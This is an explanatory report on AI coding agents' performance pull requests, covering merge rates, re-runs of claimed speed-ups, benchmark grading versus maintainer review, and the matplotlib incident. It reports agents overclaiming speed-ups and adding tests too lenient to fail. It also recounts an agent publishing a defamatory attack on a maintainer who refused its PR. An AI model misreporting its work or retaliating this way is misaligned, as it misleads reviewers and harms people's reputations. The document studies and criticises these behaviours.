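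In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested for bias by having 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly described the author as a junior or a very senior engineer, and stated whether the author had used AI.

The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author. But when the job title led them to think a junior colleague had written the same code, they rated it as slightly lower in quality, less readable and less secure, and they rated the author as slightly less competent. They left about as many comments either way.

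The result is encouraging for people who disclose that they used AI, at least when their colleagues also use it to write code, as almost 98% of the participants did. Some participants may have missed the label, which would hide an effect, and they only rated the code, without deciding whether to merge or reject it. The label also described a person using a tool, so the result may not apply to a bot account like Devin's. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues that is closer to that situation, in which engineers rejected patches labelled as machine-written more often than those labelled as human-written. But that experiment took place before large language models, when reviewers had less reason to expect good code from a machine.

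Trust and bias can both contribute to the same gap. In code reviews at Google, senior engineers get much less pushback than junior ones. Butler and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that bias in how reviewers treat identical code could account for a third of that difference. The rest could come from real differences in the engineers' code and tasks. Nobody has made a similar estimate for bots and people in open source, and there is no reason to expect the same proportion.

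Qi and colleagues' data can't show whether the sender's record itself affects the decision, because nobody assigned the PRs to senders or repositories at random. An earlier merge rate reflects the maintainers' attitude, the operator's habits and the quality of the agent's previous work, and adjusting for the patch's measured properties doesn't separate them. A better test would send the same patches to similar repositories and randomly list a bot or a person as the author. The maintainers would have to consent, and once they knew about the study, they might read the bot's PRs more carefully than usual.

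## Speed-up pull requests: which are merged and which are really faster

A repository's history with agents helps predict whether it will merge the next performance fix, but not whether that fix makes the software faster. When researchers re-ran agents' performance fixes, many showed no speed gain, including some that projects had merged. Few of the merged PRs they re-ran included a test that could have revealed the lack of a gain.

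### Why a speed-up is hard to judge

A bug fix can include a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. That rarely works for a speed-up, because the old code already gives the right answer. Passing tests suggest that the change hasn't broken anything they cover, but somebody has to time both versions to find out whether the new one is faster.

Whether a pull request makes a program faster depends on the workload, meaning the task and the amount of data the program handles during the timing. Qi and colleagues timed a fix to java-util, a library of Java tools, that changed how a small map finds a key. The fix replaced a linear scan, which checks the keys one at a time, with a binary search, which repeatedly checks the middle key of a sorted list and discards the half that can't contain the target.

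The PR's binary search ran 9% slower than the linear scan on the four keys used in the PR, but 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys. With four keys, a linear scan needs at most four checks, so a binary search saves almost nothing and its extra steps take time. With 600 keys, a linear scan needs about 300 checks on average to find a key, while a binary search needs at most ten. Whether the change helps the library's users therefore depends on how large their maps are, which these timings don't measure.

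The new code also had a bug. Its binary search could miss a key if the program had inserted the keys in descending order, because a binary search only works when the keys are in the order it expects. For example, a search for 10 in the list 40, 30, 20, 10 that expects ascending numbers would check 30, move left because 10 is smaller, and never find it. The PR's tests didn't cover descending order, and the project fixed the bug later.

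Timings also vary between runs and machines. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, re-ran the reference patches from three speed-up benchmarks, three times on each of four types of cloud machine. In one benchmark, where the median patch changed the running time by 0.03%, 48 of 140 patches ran faster than the old code every time. In the other two, where the median patch cut the running time by more than half, 561 of 600 did. A single timing is therefore much better evidence of a large gain than of a small one. However, *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) reports that some large gains come from measurement errors or from shortcuts that only work on the timed task.

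### How often projects merge speed-ups

Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find 1,221 performance PRs by agents in the AIDev dataset (*How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?*). Projects rejected 36.5% of them, compared with 22.7% of agents' other PRs. They rejected performance changes to user interfaces, AI features and analytics more often than low-level work such as compiler optimizations.

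Much of that pattern may come from which agent wrote the PRs. Codex wrote over 90% of the low-level ones, and the people who run Codex usually merge its work themselves. Qi and colleagues sorted performance fixes by technique and found no overall link between technique and outcome.

In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) compared 1,130 performance PRs by agents with 1,130 by people, using data up to June 2026. Projects had merged 54.4% of the agents' PRs and 73.3% of the people's, counting open PRs as unmerged. The median time to merge was 5 hours for the agents' PRs and 19 hours for the people's.

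The agents and the people tried similar kinds of optimization. About a third of each group's PRs changed how a program stores or reaches data in memory, and about a fifth changed an algorithm. So the agents' lower merge rate doesn't seem to come from what they chose to optimize. Their patches were longer, with a median of 130.5 changed lines compared with 81 for the people's. But the researchers balanced the two groups by week and not by repository, so the agents' PRs may also have gone to stricter projects.

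### Merged fixes replace more code

Among the properties of a fix that Qi and colleagues measured, the one most consistently linked to a merge was the deleted-line share:

deleted-line share = deleted lines ÷ (added lines + deleted lines)

A patch that only adds code has a share of 0, and one that replaces each line it touches with one new line has a share of 0.5. Devin's fix at cal.com added 86 lines and deleted 24, so its share is 24 ÷ 110, or 0.22. Without the 49-line performance test included in those 86 lines, the share would be 0.39. An agent can therefore lower its share by adding a test.

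| Deleted-line share | Merged fixes | Rejected fixes |
|---|---|---|
| All six agents | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Copilot | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Codex | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Devin | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The difference within each agent matters because agents vary in both style and merge rate, and an average over all of them could confuse the two. The researchers also compared fixes within repositories. Among the 74 repositories with both merged and rejected fixes, the merged ones deleted the larger share in 50, the smaller share in 23, and an equal share in one.

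The link is fairly modest. In the full regression model, which also adjusts for the agent and the repository's history, an increase of 0.1 in the share goes with about 1.3 times the odds of a merge, which would raise a 50% chance to about 56%. In repositories that had merged 40% or less of agents' earlier PRs, the researchers found no clear link, so the shape of a patch may matter little to maintainers who rarely accept agents' work.

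Two fixes illustrate the difference. Both used caching, which means storing a result to avoid computing it again. One was for GitButler, an app for working with the version-control system Git, which looked up the user's name and email separately for every branch it displayed. Copilot wrote a new service that kept the answers for 30 seconds and connected it to other parts of the app. This changed 188 lines of production code in five files, and only 13 of those lines (7%) were deletions. A maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes, explaining that "the query system has caching built in".

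At assistant-ui, a library for building chat interfaces, Devin cached repeated calculations with a function that the project's framework already provides. It rewrote existing code in five places, changing 101 lines of production code, 45 of them deletions. The project merged the fix 19 minutes after Devin opened it. Nobody commented, so the reason for the merge is unknown, but the change added no new component to maintain. Copilot's service, by contrast, would have left GitButler with a second caching system. Copilot could probably have found the existing one by reading more of the repository.

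### Whether a reader can tell which fix was merged

Qi and colleagues also tested whether a careful reader could spot the merged fixes. They gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, each pair from a different repository. Each pair contained one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent. The model saw the two fixes in random order, with their titles, descriptions, file lists and code excerpts but not their outcomes, and picked the one it would merge.

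The model chose the merged fix in 33 of the 40 pairs, while guessing would get about 20 right. Always choosing the fix with the larger share of deleted lines would have got 24 right, and always choosing the smaller fix would have got 23. The model rated the rejected fix as adding more machinery, such as new caches or options, in 25 pairs, and the merged fix in nine. It also rated the descriptions of 14 rejected fixes and seven merged ones as overclaiming.

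The patches therefore seem to contain clues to whether they will be merged, even among PRs by the same agent in the same repository. But some of these clues may have appeared after the PR opened, because a merged patch can include improvements that reviewers asked for. The PRs are also public, so the model may have seen the outcomes in its training data. When the researchers labelled added machinery themselves, such as whether a fix created a shared cache, their labels didn't help predict merges.

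Dovhoshliubnyi, Soroush and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Actually Change?*, examined the individual edits within 216 performance PRs by agents. Edits to control flow, such as conditions and loops, were about three times as common in merged PRs as in unmerged ones. Changed names were more common in unmerged PRs. However, 78% of the changed names came from Devin, often because it had swapped one library for another, and projects merge relatively few of Devin's PRs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that maintainers dislike that kind of edit.

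### A faster step that saved nothing

A fix can achieve its claimed speed-up and still save no time overall. A module in the Thoth project loaded OpenTelemetry, a large monitoring library, as soon as it started. Copilot postponed this until the module received its first INIT command. According to the PR, the module's loading time fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13.

The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT". Every session would still load the library, only slightly later, so the PR had only moved about 157 milliseconds of work from one step to the next. Timing the loading step alone would show a 13-fold speed-up, but timing a whole session would show almost none. The PR closed about two hours after Copilot opened it.

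Other projects may have had similar doubts about postponing work. They merged 40% of the fixes that postponed work, compared with 57% of all fixes, but Qi and colleagues made so many comparisons that this difference could be due to chance.

Maintainers don't always need a measurement. In Microsoft's web framework ASP.NET Core, Copilot replaced two arrays with a list that held only the items the code needed. The change added 21 lines and deleted 16 in one file. A maintainer noted that this part of the code had no benchmark, but wrote that the change "feels straightforward to review", and the project merged it. When a change is this easy to check and doesn't make the code more complicated, a maintainer can reasonably accept it even if the gain is small.

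### What evidence the pull requests contain

Agents changed at least one test in 37% of the fixes Qi and colleagues examined, but only 11% (140 of 1,259) included a performance test or benchmark. About a third of those 140 used a toy workload. The researchers found no link between the type of test and the outcome.

| What the fix did to the tests | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Added or changed a performance test or benchmark | 51% |
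| Changed only tests of what the code does | 54% |
| Only adapted existing tests, such as by renaming something | 60% |
| Changed no tests | 58% |

Fixes that reported a measurement weren't merged more often either. About 20% of rejected fixes reported one, compared with 15% of merged fixes, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for which agent wrote the fix.

Some performance tests are too lenient to detect a problem. In the build tool Rsbuild, Copilot added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a function that took about 0.04 milliseconds before the fix. The old code passed the test, and so would code 2,000 times slower. Devin's test at cal.com was more useful because its two-second limit would catch a return to the original six seconds, but the function could still slow from 70 milliseconds to 1.9 seconds without failing the test.

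Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 13 of the 480 rejected fixes (3%). One of these was a Copilot PR to a graphics mod for the game Skyrim. The PR stored pointers to the game's data so that the code wouldn't have to look them up repeatedly. When a reviewer asked what this would save in practice, Copilot replied that "the performance gains are much smaller than initially described." The PR closed four hours after it opened.

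Agents have become more likely to report a benchmark. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the pilot for the 2026 comparison, found some form of validation in 45.7% of agents' performance PRs and 63.6% of people's. One agent's description claimed a 7,400-fold speed-up, but the PR contained no benchmark code to support it. In the larger 2026 comparison, 82.3% of agents' PRs and 80.6% of people's included validation. Among the agents' PRs with validation, the share that relied mainly on benchmarks rose from 31.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.1% a year later, slightly above the 58.7% for people.

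"Validation" is used loosely here, since it includes an argument that the new code should be faster, even if nobody ran it. About half of the validated PRs in each group included no performance figure. Peng and colleagues didn't run any of the code, and they warn that agents may have learned to write plausible benchmark reports without getting better at measuring performance.

PRs also seldom mentioned the drawbacks of a speed-up. Caching usually uses more memory to save time, but among 96 caching and buffering PRs that reported a gain in speed or data access, only 17 also reported using more memory. The share was about the same for agents and people.

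*Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter definition of evidence to 1,343 performance PRs by agents in Python code. Of these, 57.3% offered only reasoning or no evidence, 16.5% cited a benchmark, and 31.4% stated how large the gain was.

### Re-running rejected speed-ups

To check whether agents' claims were true, Qi and colleagues selected 30 rejected fixes whose PRs reported a measurement. They could run only 23, because three needed a live database and four were very large Rust builds. A Claude Opus agent, which didn't know what the project had decided, built the code before and after each fix. It ran the same workload three times on each version and compared the median running time or the median use of another resource, such as memory.

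The researchers counted a claim as reproduced if the measured improvement was at least half the claimed one. They defined improvement as the speed-up minus 1, because a speed-up of 1× means no change. A claim of 3× is an improvement of 2, so the fix had to achieve an improvement of at least 1, which is a speed-up of 2×. If the PR gave no number, the fix had to reach 1.2×.

Six of the 23 claims held, and another four partly held, meaning that the new code was faster but fell short of the claim. The other 13 didn't hold. The median speed-up was 1.02×.

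Of the 13 failures, six ran slower and five showed no measurable change. One crashed, and another lacked the change its description claimed. At Rsbuild, an agent claimed that a function for removing redundant file paths would run two to seven times as fast, but with 1,000 paths, the new version took about 2.5 times as long as the old one.

Some of the gains were real and large. In Kibo, a collection of interface components, the number of times a chart redrew itself fell 37-fold. But two of the ten fixes whose speed-ups fully or partly held up had broken something. One made browser-use, a tool that lets AI agents operate a web browser, 1.19 times as fast. A timing alone would not show that the new version skipped work, finding only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on the test page.

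Most of the PR threads give no reason for the decision, and they rarely show whether anyone checked the claim, so these results don't show that maintainers rejected the fixes because the claims were false. The results also depend heavily on the agent that ran the code, because it wrote the workload for 16 of the 23 fixes. If its workload missed the situation a fix was meant to improve, a good fix would look useless.

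### Re-running merged speed-ups

Qi and colleagues tested merged fixes more thoroughly. They picked 30 of the 216 that had changed a test file, choosing ones they could build and run without a network, database, graphics processor or user interface. They timed each fix at three sizes: the size in the PR's own test, a much larger size, and either the size in the PR's claim or the largest practical size. At each size, they ran the old and new versions 12 times each, alternating between them so that a temporary machine slowdown would affect both.

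Eighteen of the 30 fixes were clearly faster at the largest size, by at least 5%, and also reached any number the PR had claimed. Three were faster but fell short of their claim, six showed no gain of at least 5%, and three were slower. Eight fixes, including some of those 18, were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes.

The PRs' own tests would have missed most of this. The tests could run on the old code for 28 of the 30 fixes, and for 17 of those they also passed on it. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason. In four cases, including java-util, some of the PR's tests failed on the merged code.

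The researchers then generated new tests for the lines each fix had changed, and compared the outputs of the old and new code. Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed the code's behaviour in a way the description didn't mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. One fix, to a library that controls user permissions, could deny a user something that one of their roles allowed. Another made a statistics function inaccurate for data with large values. The researchers judged speed and behaviour separately, so a fix can be faster and still be among the 14.

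Careful reading can also show that a short patch does nothing. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, merged a 19-line fix by Codex four minutes after opening it. The fix was meant to save the results of a calculation so that zooming wouldn't repeat it. The new code checks whether it has already saved results for the current audio, but it never records which audio they came from, so it repeats the calculation anyway.

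Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered a speed-up, while 6 of 23 rejected speed-up claims held up. The researchers chose and judged the two groups differently, so this difference doesn't show that maintainers can recognize good fixes.

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers chose them | The PR reported a measurement | The fix changed a test and was practical to run |
| Workload | One, usually written by an AI agent | Three sizes |
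| Runs of each version | 3 | 12 at each size |
| Speed-up needed if the PR claimed 3× | 2× | About 3× |
| Speed-up needed if the PR gave no number | 1.2× | About 1.05×, and statistically clear |
| Passed | 6 of 23 | 18 of 30 |
| Faster, but didn't pass | 4 of 23 | 3 of 30 |
| Not faster, or failed in another way | 13 of 23 | 9 of 30 |

The merged and rejected groups are judged by different standards. If a PR claimed a 3× speed-up and the researchers measured 2×, the claim would hold in the rejected group but fall short in the merged group. If a PR gave no number and its code ran reliably 10% faster, it would deliver in the merged group but only partly hold in the rejected group. Only 10 of the 30 merged fixes claimed a number, and four of those reached it, so much of the merged group's success came from fixes that gave no number.

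Neither group is a representative sample of agents' speed-ups. The researchers chose merged fixes that were easy to run. These were often small changes whose gains can easily disappear, so the failure rate may be higher than usual. All the fixes date from before the end of October 2025, and newer agents may do better.

### Results from another research group

Sehgal and colleagues tested 82 performance PRs by agents, drawn from a newer release of AIDev. They had Claude Code write a workload for each PR from the old and new code, but hid the PR's description so that it wouldn't design the workload around the claimed speed-up. The workload normally had to run at least 80% of the lines the PR added or changed. They then timed each version ten times, and counted a PR as faster only if the median time fell by at least 5% and every run of the new code was faster than every run of the old.

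Of the 82 PRs, 32 made the program faster, 28 had no clear effect on speed and 22 made it slower. The program's output changed in 42 of the 82, sometimes because of a new default setting or error message that may have been intentional. Only 14 PRs made the program faster without changing its output.

A PR can also shorten a program's running time while using more of another resource. One PR to iPhotron, a photo manager, cut the time from 2.60 to 2.28 seconds but used 32% more processor time, because it spread the work over 32 threads instead of 19. That may be worthwhile on an idle desktop computer but not on a busy server. In all, 21 of the 82 PRs clearly worsened the program's use of at least one resource, such as memory or processor time.

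Both research groups found many speed-ups that didn't appear when somebody else ran the code, so their results support each other. But the results aren't fully independent, because both groups used Claude models to run the tests or write workloads, and a weakness in how those models design workloads could affect both. Hiding the description also creates a risk, because an agent that doesn't know a fix adds a cache may never repeat the request that the cache would speed up.

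The workload can also exaggerate a failure. Another iPhotron PR made the program reuse thumbnails it had already generated. The new code took 10.19 seconds instead of 0.90, apparently because it kept listing the contents of the thumbnail folder, where Claude Code's workload had placed 500 unrelated files. A user with fewer files in that folder might never notice the slowdown.

The 82 PRs cover only Python code, as many as 15 come from a single repository, and the paper doesn't separate merged PRs from rejected ones. The researchers call the results preliminary and are working through a larger set of 949.

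This kind of check is already fairly cheap. Claude Code produced a usable workload for 91 of the first 150 PRs, at about $0.37 per PR. Many of the others needed an outside service or a graphics processor, or only added new code, so there was no old version to time. A maintainer would still have to judge whether a usable workload resembles what the project's users do.

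## The matplotlib case: a measured speed-up refused for other reasons

In February 2026, a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib closed an agent's performance pull request without disputing that the new code was faster. In response, the agent published an attack on the maintainer, which drew most of the attention. The refusal also matters because it shows what a project may care about besides whether a patch works.

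### An issue meant for a newcomer

Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, found a possible speed-up and posted an issue about it labeled "Good first issue", which projects use for easy tasks that can teach a newcomer how to contribute. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts about the case, Shambaugh says writing up the issue and running the benchmarks took longer than making the change would have.

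The issue concerned column_stack, a function in the numerical library NumPy that joins lists as the columns of a table. Suppose a chart has horizontal coordinates 1, 2, 3 and vertical coordinates 4, 5, 6. The function alternates between the lists and stores 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. The proposed replacement, vstack().T, copies each list whole, which is often quicker, and stores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. NumPy then treats the two rows as columns without moving any data.

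On 10 February, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun took up the issue. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an AI model a personality and leave it to act online. In *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent describes using a script to replace all 52 uses of column_stack in 20 files. The automated tests failed almost immediately, because column_stack can also attach a single list to an existing table, and the replacement can't. The agent cut the change back, and its later post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists three replacements in three files.

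Shambaugh looked at the account's profile, found a website that identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and closed pull request 31132. According to the agent, the closing comment said the issue was "intended for human contributors".

### What the speed-up was worth

The two reported timings compare the old and new function calls. The agent probably took them from the issue, since Shambaugh had already run the benchmarks.

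| | First timing | Second timing |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 20.63 µs | 36.47 µs |
| New code | 13.18 µs | 27.67 µs |
| Time saved per call | 7.45 µs | 8.80 µs |
| Reduction in time | 36% | 24% |
| Speed-up | 1.57× | 1.32× |
| Calls needed to save a tenth of a second | 13,400 | 11,400 |
| Calls needed to save ten minutes | 80.5 million | 68.2 million |

A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second, so a program that made 1,000 of these calls to draw a chart would finish about 7 to 9 milliseconds sooner, which nobody would notice. If reviewing the patch took ten minutes, the new code would have to run roughly 70 to 80 million times to save that much computer time.

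The second timing shows a larger saving despite its smaller percentage. In its main complaint, the agent compared only percentages, which don't show how much time each change saves. It called it hypocrisy to refuse its 36% speed-up when matplotlib had merged an earlier 25% one by Shambaugh. But 25% off a step that takes ten milliseconds saves 2,500 µs, over 300 times as much as the agent's patch saved per call.

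Shambaugh writes that after further discussion the maintainers judged the improvement "too fragile / machine-specific and not worth the effort", so they wouldn't have merged the code anyway. Shambaugh doesn't explain what made it fragile. One possible problem is that the new version stores each point's two coordinates far apart. A later step that reads the points one by one might then run slower and cancel some of the speed-up, which timing the function call alone would miss.

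### The maintainers' reasons

The maintainers reached this judgment only after Shambaugh had closed the PR, so it can't have been the reason for closing it. Tim Hoffmann, another core developer, explained the project's reasoning in the discussion below the PR. According to Fuqua's summary in *The Agentic Smack-Down*, Hoffmann said that beginner issues let people practise following a project's guidelines and responding to reviewers. He also mentioned the burden that agents' PRs put on the few core developers who review code.

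Shambaugh added that runtime performance is one goal among many, alongside review burden, trust, communication and community health. These goals can conflict even when everyone agrees that a change makes the code faster. The maintainers could have written this patch in minutes, but they left it for a newcomer who might enjoy the task and stay to help with harder ones. The delay did almost no harm, since the code already worked.

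The agent recorded what it had learned and planned to look for more "good first issue" tasks to build experience. But matplotlib's maintainers had little reason to expect it to become a long-term contributor, because someone else controlled whether it kept running. Its account went inactive soon after the operator came forward.

It is less clear how easily the agent could have known the rules in advance. In an earlier version of its *Contributing guide*, matplotlib asked people who used AI to understand their changes and be able to explain them, but didn't say it would close AI-generated PRs on beginner issues. Fuqua describes the policy at the time of the case as requiring a person to review AI-generated code before submitting it. By June 2026, the guide said that maintainers would close AI-generated PRs on beginner issues, and it barred outside agents from opening PRs or commenting.

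Shambaugh told the agent that it could have learned from the comments on the issue that the project wouldn't accept its work. The agent had time to research the maintainer's past contributions, so it seems reasonable to expect it to have read those comments too.

### "Judge the code, not the coder"

After the closure, the agent commented on the PR, "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument behind this slogan is serious. A program runs the same way and benefits its users equally whoever wrote it, and if maintainers can refuse a patch because of its author, they can reject good work out of dislike. De Icaza's complaint that strict rules punish honesty also applies here, because the agent's website openly identified it as an AI, and Shambaugh used that information to close the PR before anyone had found a fault in the patch.

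Matplotlib's wide use strengthens the argument. The library has about 130 million downloads a month, according to the part of Shambaugh's first post preserved in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. If each download led to just one of these calls, the patch would save about 16 minutes of computer time a month. In under three weeks, it would save as much time as a ten-minute review takes, and it would keep saving time after that.

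But that total is made up of savings too small for any one person to use, while the ten minutes come from one volunteer who could spend them on another contribution. Small savings add up for someone paying for many servers, if the new code is faster on those servers. The maintainers came to doubt that it would be faster everywhere, so they would probably have rejected the patch even if they had judged only the code.

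This doesn't fully justify the closure. One reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human newcomer would also have been annoyed to spend time on a change the project then decided it didn't want. Another replied that a person could at least have learned from the feedback. Both points seem fair. The maintainers could have checked whether the gain was reliable before offering the task to beginners, but a rejected first attempt can still teach someone how the project works.

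Merging the patch would have done matplotlib fairly little harm. Three similar edits don't take long to review, so review time is a weak reason to refuse this PR. It is a better reason for a general rule, because an agent can send such patches to any number of projects. The greater harm would have been losing the beginner task, and probably others after it if agents could take them as soon as they appeared.

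Relying on the agent's explanation of its code also carried some risk. In its first post, the agent listed vstack().T as a safe replacement for column_stack when joining two lists or two tables, but the rule is wrong for tables. If each table has three rows and two columns, column_stack produces three rows and four columns, while vstack().T produces two rows and six columns. Fuqua describes the final patch as correctly limited, so the mistake apparently didn't affect it, but a maintainer who later followed the agent's rule could have broken something.

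Without the change, users lost at most a few microseconds per call, and perhaps nothing on some machines. Anyone on the project could still have made the same edits if the maintainers had changed their minds.

The slogan is right about correctness. Whether a patch gives correct results doesn't depend on its author, and a maintainer who says it is wrong should be able to point to the fault. But the author's identity is still relevant to the decision to merge, because merging commits the project to maintaining the code and, in this case, would have used up a task created for somebody else.

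### The attack and the operator's account

On 11 February, the agent published a post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it from the closed PR. After searching Shambaugh's contributions and personal information, the agent attributed the closure to prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as facts. In *Two Hours of War*, the agent called its response a "counterattack" and listed "Fight back" among its lessons.

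The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments they had seen sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. This is only an impression, but it suggests the attack did some damage. Ars Technica then published, and later withdrew, a story about the case containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh.

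The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh quotes the operator calling the project a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, open PRs and blog about its work, and had it schedule most of this itself. When the agent reported a comment on a PR, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

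The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

These sources support some parts of the story much better than others.

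| Part of the story | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The account opened the PR, linked to the attack and later apologized | Public posts and GitHub activity |
| These actions fell within one 59-hour stretch of activity | Shambaugh's analysis of the public activity |
| The operator neither requested the attack nor read it first | The operator's anonymous statement |
| The personality file made the attack more likely | An inference from the file's wording |
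| The agent rewrote parts of its own personality file | A possibility that neither the operator nor Shambaugh could confirm |

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Some of the evidence behind these estimates doesn't distinguish between the first two possibilities. For example, the posts have many marks of AI writing, and they appeared too quickly for someone to have researched and written them by hand. This suggests a model produced the text, but it could have done so just as quickly at the operator's request.

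The agent's account of its personality file matches the operator's, but the operator controlled the agent, so the two accounts aren't independent. Nobody has published logs of their private messages. Willison thought it was plausible that an OpenClaw agent would behave this way on its own, but noted that it is also very easy to prompt one to do this.

The operator is responsible whether or not they asked for the attack. Giving an agent a combative personality and a public blog, then telling it not to ask before replying, takes an obvious risk with other people's reputations. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator had left the agent running for six days after the attack.

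### Two failures with different remedies

The agent first submitted a change that the project didn't want from it, then retaliated when a maintainer refused it. Submitting the change was a common mistake and easy to fix. Shambaugh calls closing the PR "routine", and if the agent had stopped there, the incident would have taken a few minutes of the project's time.

Better checks before starting work could have prevented it. The agent's personality file told it to read the documentation and check the context, but as a way to solve problems without asking for help. The agent also needed to find out whether the project would accept the work. An operator can require an agent to read an issue's label and comments and the project's AI policy before editing anything, and to choose another task if the rules exclude it. Projects can help by stating the restriction in the issue itself, where an agent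 or a hurried person is most likely to see it.

The matplotlib forum post *mplot3d plot_surface performance* shows how a contributor can check whether a change is wanted before submitting it. The contributor had a prototype that cut one measured time for 3D surface plots from 537 to 188 milliseconds on the largest example and from 5.6 to 2.3 milliseconds on the smallest. Even the smaller saving is more than 400 times the agent's saving per call. The contributor asked whether a special method for these plots would be in scope for matplotlib, which a maintainer could answer without reviewing any code, and didn't propose merging the prototype.

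Checking first wouldn't have prevented the second failure. Even an agent that chooses its tasks well will have some pull requests refused, sometimes mistakenly. The attack would have been wrong even if the patch had been excellent and Shambaugh had closed it for a bad reason. Shambaugh told the agent that when it disagreed with a decision, it should first ask for an explanation.

The remedy for retaliation is to limit what an agent can do after a refusal. An operator could let it ask one question on the PR before moving on, and could hold any post about a named person until someone has read it. Those limits would work whether the hostility came from the personality file or the model, but they can't stop an operator who wants an attack. They also wouldn't reduce the number of unwanted PRs, since a polite agent can still take every beginner issue in a project.

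After the agent reported the angry reactions to its post, the operator, by their own account, told it only "you should act more professional". The agent could still publish its next post without anyone reading it first.

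## Code that passes tests but would not be merged

Matplotlib's maintainers had reasons to refuse the agent's patch that had little to do with whether it worked. Coding benchmarks usually use automated tests to measure only whether a patch works. When maintainers reviewed patches that had passed such tests, they accepted fewer than half as submitted. The rest had problems in the code itself. Newer benchmarks are designed to grade whether a maintainer would merge a patch, but they still evaluate each patch separately from the project's other work.

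### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Each problem is an issue that the project has already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix.

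OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two sets of tests decide whether an agent has solved a problem. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. The second set passes on the old code, so a failure there means the patch broke something. The agent sees neither set, and its patch must pass every test in both.

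For example, one issue reported that the web framework Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. The project fixed this by changing the end of two regular expressions. An agent could instead add a separate 40-line check elsewhere. If the check rejected those usernames and still accepted valid ones, both patches would get a full score, although the second would give Django's maintainers more code to look after.

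The score also leaves out any tests the agent writes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch, a research group that runs the benchmark, tells models not to modify the tests, because the project's own tests will grade the patch. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function and then fail because the hidden tests use the old name.

### A first comparison in 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with a person's judgement of the same work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gave 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The agent passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

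The researchers then read 15 of the agent's PRs and judged that none was ready to merge. Four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three broke the project's rules on formatting or types, and one didn't do its main job properly.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of those four mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had taken. This is a rough estimate from very few PRs, by people who didn't maintain the projects. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the agent had only basic tools. Still, apart from the main functionality, the PRs that passed had much the same problems as those that failed, so passing the tests indicated little about the rest of the work.

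### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four actual maintainers reviewed 296 PRs by five AI models. Two of the maintainers came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The PRs covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified; 265 had apparently passed the automated tests and 31 had failed them.

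The maintainers worked on GitHub in private copies of their projects. They knew some of the PRs came from people, but not which ones. They either accepted each PR or requested changes and gave the main reason. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, so the researchers told them the patches had passed a set of tests. The researchers also told them not to object to missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. This instruction made the review more lenient than a real one, which would have helped all four of the test-passing PRs from 2025.

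Reviewers don't always agree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged, and accepted about 68% of them.

### Adjusting for the reviewers' strictness

It would be unfair to expect 100% from an agent when the projects' own fixes got 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by the human one:

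adjusted merge rate = share of the model's patches that maintainers accepted ÷ 0.68

A model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Its automated score stays the same, because all the human patches pass the tests.

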